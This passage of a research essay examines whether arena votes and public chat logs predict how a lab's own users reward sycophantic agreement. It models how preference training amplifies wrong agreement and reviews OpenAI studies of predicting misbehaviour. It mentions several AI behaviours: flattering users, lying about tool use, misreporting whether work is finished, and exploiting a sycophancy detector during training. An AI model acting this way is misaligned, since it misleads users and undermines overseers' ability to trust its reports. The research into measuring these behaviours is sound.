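where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

In the arena, answers that wrongly agreed beat answers that didn't about 55% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, that corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points. If every wrongly agreeing answer had this lead over every correction, training would multiply the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2β). For a model that starts by wrongly agreeing 30% of the time, the results would be:

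| Strength of training (β) | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Rate of wrong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 10 | 7.39 | 76% |

The votes are the same in every row, so a small preference can lead to a slight change or a drastic one.

The model's starting point matters too, because training has little to reinforce if the model almost never agrees wrongly. When given no information about the user, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested wrongly agreed with between 0.2% and 48% of the messages. With the same lead and a β of 5, a model that started at 0.2% would rise to only about 0.5%, and one that started at 48% would rise to about 71%.

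Agreement can have a positive margin and still get a lower average reward than correction, because rewards correspond to log-odds, so a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, if 90% of the agreeing answers to a question each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of the votes, a margin of +8 points. But its average reward is 0.09 lower than that of corrections, since 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.09.

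Very gentle training on that reward would make the model agree slightly less. With a β above about 0.1, it would agree more, because training would suppress the absurd answers and favour the popular ones. Researchers would therefore need the full spread of rewards, as well as the margin, to predict even whether agreement would rise or fall.

Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

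They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The average effect can therefore be small even when there are larger changes in opposite directions, and a lab whose users ask more of the first kind of question could get a more sycophantic model from the same reward. The questions had factual answers, so the experiment doesn't show how common this is for moral disputes.

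Other rewards can also cancel the effect entirely. In the table above, subtracting 0.2 points from every wrongly agreeing answer would keep the rate at 30% however strongly the model was optimized. Shapira and colleagues derive the general form of this penalty, which stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. To use it, a lab would need to detect wrong agreement reliably, and a model in training might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

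Labs already use other rewards to offset their users' tastes, as Meta did when it rewarded predicted hearts, so a chatbot may seldom flatter its users even if they strongly prefer flattery.

### Testing WildChat against ChatGPT

OpenAI has run the most direct comparison of public and production conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next answer. An AI grader checked the answers for problems such as sexual content or lying about the use of tools. After the release, they ran the same checks on real traffic.

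They repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions of which of two models would have less of a given problem were correct 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

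*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of problem. Predictions from WildChat separated common problems from rare ones reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual rates. Tests with WildChat also showed that GPT-5.1 had learned to use web search as a calculator, which it did at about the same rate as in ChatGPT. This is impressive given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old and written with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

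The predictions were much worse for six problems connected with agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools or works through many steps. These problems include misreporting whether work is finished and promising to carry on in the background. WildChat contains few agentic tasks.

Neither study measured whether users liked the answers. Sheahan and Carroll's list of problems includes emotional reliance and mental health, but not sycophancy. The studies used the same grader for both sets of conversations, so they test whether the conversations are alike, the (p − q) part of the formula, but not the (M − m) part. Even that test is imperfect, because in a separate analysis of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mostly from technical differences between their simulation and the live product.

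An average error of a factor of 2.44 is small enough to distinguish a problem that occurs once in 100 answers from one that occurs once in 10,000, but it would be far too large for estimating a preference margin. If the arena's +8.6 were off by the same factor, the true figure for a lab's users could be as low as +3.5 or as high as +21.

OpenAI's production sample also left out some of the conversations most relevant to flattery. It included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it excluded Temporary Chats, which people may choose for private subjects. So even this comparison may understate how much personal advice people seek from ChatGPT.

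OpenAI could extend the method to sycophancy, since it describes the method as suitable for any property of a deployed model. The company could grade answers to WildChat and ChatGPT messages for mistaken agreement with the user and publish both rates. This would show whether public conversations elicit as much sycophancy as private ones, but not whether users reward it.

OpenAI uses its users' reactions to look for misbehaviour. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then consider whether the chatbot caused it. This method is poorly suited to finding flattery, because successful flattery improves the user's mood.

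### Testing votes in other settings

A few studies come closer to testing how people judge by comparing votes from different settings. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for a popular code editor that offers programmers two completions for their code. Programmers accept the top or bottom suggestion with a keypress, which counts as a vote. Because they were doing their own work, their choices resemble production feedback more than votes on a comparison website do.

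Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, 0.48 with its general ranking, and 0.10 or lower with three standard coding tests. Arena votes therefore matched working programmers' choices better than the tests did. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be weak or very strong.

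The tasks differed as well as the setting. Programmers using the extension mostly wanted a model to fill a gap in existing code, a task that made up only 2.6% of the arena's coding prompts. The rankings may therefore disagree partly because some models are better at filling gaps, even if the two groups have the same tastes.

Scale AI tested the effect of the setting more directly after GPT-5 did surprisingly badly in its arena, where people vote during ordinary chats. It had annotators write prompts and rate pairs of answers solely to evaluate the models. GPT-5 still lost often, so voting mid-conversation did not fully explain its poor results. This mildly supports applying votes from one setting to another, but the evidence is limited to one model's overall results.

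*Inclusion Arena* (2025) collects votes inside working AI applications and reports that they are more consistent than general crowdsourced votes. If these voters prefer model A to B and B to C, they are more likely than crowdsourced voters to prefer A to C. More consistent votes make the ranking more reliable, but flattering models can still rank higher if people consistently prefer flattery.

All these comparisons rank models by overall preference. Two groups could rank ten models identically and still differ in how much they reward agreement, as long as the best models won for other reasons.

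### The missing test

No lab appears to have published a test in which arena voters and its own users judge the same pairs of answers. In such a test, one model could write both answers in each pair, one agreeing with the user's claim and the other correcting it, with the same length and tone. Both groups would vote without knowing which model wrote the answers. The difference between the two groups' margins for each kind of claim would be the missing (M − m).

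If ties in agreeableness were as common as in the arena data, the test would need about 3,000 comparisons per group for each kind of claim to detect a five-point difference between the groups, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. Collecting that many for common kinds of claim would probably be quick on ChatGPT and slower on the arena.

A drawback of using identical pairs is that most people would be judging answers to someone else's question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they are more likely to share the mistaken belief in it. If they are right, arena voters and a lab's users might judge answers to strangers' claims alike but differ on answers to their own, and the test would not detect that difference.

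Researchers could instead let people ask their own questions in both places and have the same model answer each question twice, under the same two sets of instructions. The two groups would no longer see identical answers, but the two answers to each question would still differ in the same way. The lab could also show some of its users only one of the two answers and ask for a thumbs rating, to learn how votes translate into thumbs. To avoid giving people dangerous advice, researchers would have to leave out high-stakes questions, even though arena voters favoured agreement most on those.

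Meta could run an easier test with its existing tools. Its researchers built both the agreeability grader and P[Love], the model that predicts heart reactions. They could apply P[Love] to released arena conversations and count how often the answer with more predicted hearts also won the vote, separately for valid and invalid claims. Predictions can't replace real reactions, especially since P[Love] is poor at telling true answers from false ones, but the result would still connect arena votes to feedback from a lab's own users.

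Labs that show users two answers side by side could get better estimates by running the grader on those choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have released their code, so a lab could calculate the margins for its own users and publish them in a table like the one above without any conversation leaving the company.
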